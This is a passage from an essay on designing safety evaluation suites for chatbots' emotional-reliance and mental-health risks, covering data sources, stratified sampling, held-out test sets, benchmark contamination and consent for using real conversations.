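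| Source | Job in the suite | Example for emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Set each stratum's share and supply typical conversations | The 0.03% of messages that show heightened attachment |
| Surveys | Add people whom the logs miss or misidentify | Children under 13, who may have given a false age |
| Incident reports and donated chats | Add kinds of failure nobody had listed | A user pasting in a message meant to revive a chatbot's personality |
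| Trials | Show which replies harm people, and how much | Four weeks of a warmer model increasing the wish for AI companionship |
| Expert adversarial tests | Look for rare catastrophes and uses nobody has seen yet | A companion that can telephone a lonely user first (invented) |

Developers can add a stratum based on evidence from any source, but they should use only logs to set its share of traffic, and they should never delete a stratum because its share is low. If they have no reliable share for a new stratum, they can still measure its failure rate and report that rate separately until they can measure how common the use is.

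Trial results can also be used to check the graders. In the British trial that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship, attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell at the highest. Kaffee and colleagues categorise human-like warmth as reinforcing companionship, which might suggest penalising models more the warmer they are, but a grader that did so would put the trial's models in the wrong order.

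A developer needs experts to test for failures too rare to turn up in a replay. A clinician, for example, can guess what might lead to such a failure and write that conversation. The resulting test can show that the failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. If the model passes, that is weak reassurance, because the clinician may not have thought of the right conversation.

Evaluators should also compare the suite's results with real conversations after release. *Beyond Simulations* does this for mental health by repeating four published safety tests and then auditing 20,000 real conversations with a chatbot built for mental health. If the suite predicts failures that hardly ever occur, its cases are probably unrealistic. If users encounter failures that the suite never produced, it is missing cases.

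### Objections to testing by use

The most common uses are not necessarily the most important. Weighting cases by severity and setting minimum numbers of cases deal with most of this problem, and the remaining disagreement is about values. Usage data keeps the developer from assuming that a use is rare because nobody on the team does it, but somebody still has to decide how much a lonely person's lost friendships matter compared with a wrong tax answer.

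Past use can't show what people will do with a new feature, so every share in the table may be wrong once the feature arrives. This is a harder problem, and it affects replays too. Published tests are little help, since only two of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues examined tested for entirely unforeseen risks. A developer could reserve a fixed part of the suite, perhaps a tenth, for uses that experts expect from the new feature. It could then release the feature to a small group who agree to have their conversations read, and recalculate the shares before releasing it to everyone.

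Testing a use may also seem to endorse it, and US regulators can treat a company's knowledge of an unadvertised use as evidence of intent. But a developer can test the safety of a use without recommending it, just as carmakers run crash tests without recommending crashes. How much a test seems to endorse a use depends on what it measures. VERA-MH checks only whether a chatbot is safe for someone at risk, and its designers say that it does not measure whether the chatbot works as a treatment. A score for good therapy would come closer to a recommendation, particularly in an advertisement. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the leading models can support "careful use for low-risk emotional support", which goes further than a safety test needs to. A developer can publish its product's failures, repeat that the product isn't a treatment, and keep the score out of its marketing.

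Spring Health's use of VERA-MH shows how easily a safety test can turn into marketing. The company helped develop the test, ran its own chatbot through it, updated the chatbot's protocols in response, and then announced that its score had improved to 82 out of 100 and was higher than those of general-purpose chatbots. The changes may well have made the product safer, but the comparison is weak evidence of which chatbot would do better on new cases. A company that helps design a test, studies its mistakes on it and then retakes it should expect to beat competitors that may have done none of these things.

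### Keeping the test cases useful

Training on test cases is the surest way to make their results misleading, because the model can learn the answers without learning the behaviour. Using the cases to choose between models can also make the results misleading. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which fails on 5% of emotional reliance cases overall, and tests them all on the same 300 cases. By luck alone, the best version will typically fail on under 3%. If the developer releases that version and reports that score, it will be claiming a large improvement even though the true failure rate is still 5%.

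Test designers disagree about how much to keep secret. Belli and colleagues publish everything so that anyone can check the method. They generate new conversations for every run, but admit that developers could still tune a model to the 100 fixed users. Vowels and colleagues publish their methods and scores but withhold the cases, the scoring examples and the transcripts, and they plan to add harder cases regularly. Withholding this material protects the test but leaves outsiders less able to check it. A developer could publish an older part of its suite for scrutiny and keep the current part private.

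Holding cases back and replacing them regularly would solve most of these problems. The following rules are a proposal, and the exact numbers matter less than fixing them in advance:

1. Split the cases into three sets. Staff may train on the first and use the second to compare versions. An outside group keeps the third and runs it only on the version the developer intends to release.
2. Put everything that comes from one user, one incident or one invented character into the same set. Otherwise a model can train on the first half of someone's story and meet the second half in the test.
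3. Replace a quarter of the sampled cases every three months with recent conversations, and recalculate the shares at the same time. Do it sooner if a major feature arrives or a stratum's share doubles.
4. Add a new kind of failure within a month of a credible incident report. Write several variations, and hold some of them back from the engineers who are fixing it.
5. Run the old model on the new cases whenever the suite changes. Without a rerun, nobody can tell a better model from an easier test, which was the difficulty with OpenAI's changing scores for GPT-5.
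6. Have clinicians recheck a sample of the grades after every change of grading model or rubric, including replies that the grader passed.

The difference in failure rates between the second set and the third is worth publishing. If a model fails on 2% of the cases staff have been working with and 6% of the sealed ones, the developer has probably fitted the model to its own test, and 6% is the better estimate. Once staff have studied the sealed failures to fix them, those cases belong in the first set, and the outside group needs new ones.

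Using real conversations also creates obligations to the people who had them. Anthropic used conversations that people had chosen to share, which is considerate but skews the sample, because people in despair seldom press a feedback button. A developer that samples more widely needs permission, has to remove identifying details, and should delete a case if the person later withdraws permission. It can keep the test by writing an invented conversation with the same structure, as Anthropic did for training, and checking that earlier models fail on it about as often as they did on the original.

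Goh and colleagues advise retesting periodically after release and warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk. If a model passes all 300 cases in a stratum, its true failure rate there could still be about 1%. If 0.05% of messages involve suicidal thoughts or plans, and people send 2.6 billion messages a day, a 1% failure rate would mean about 13,000 bad replies to such messages a day.
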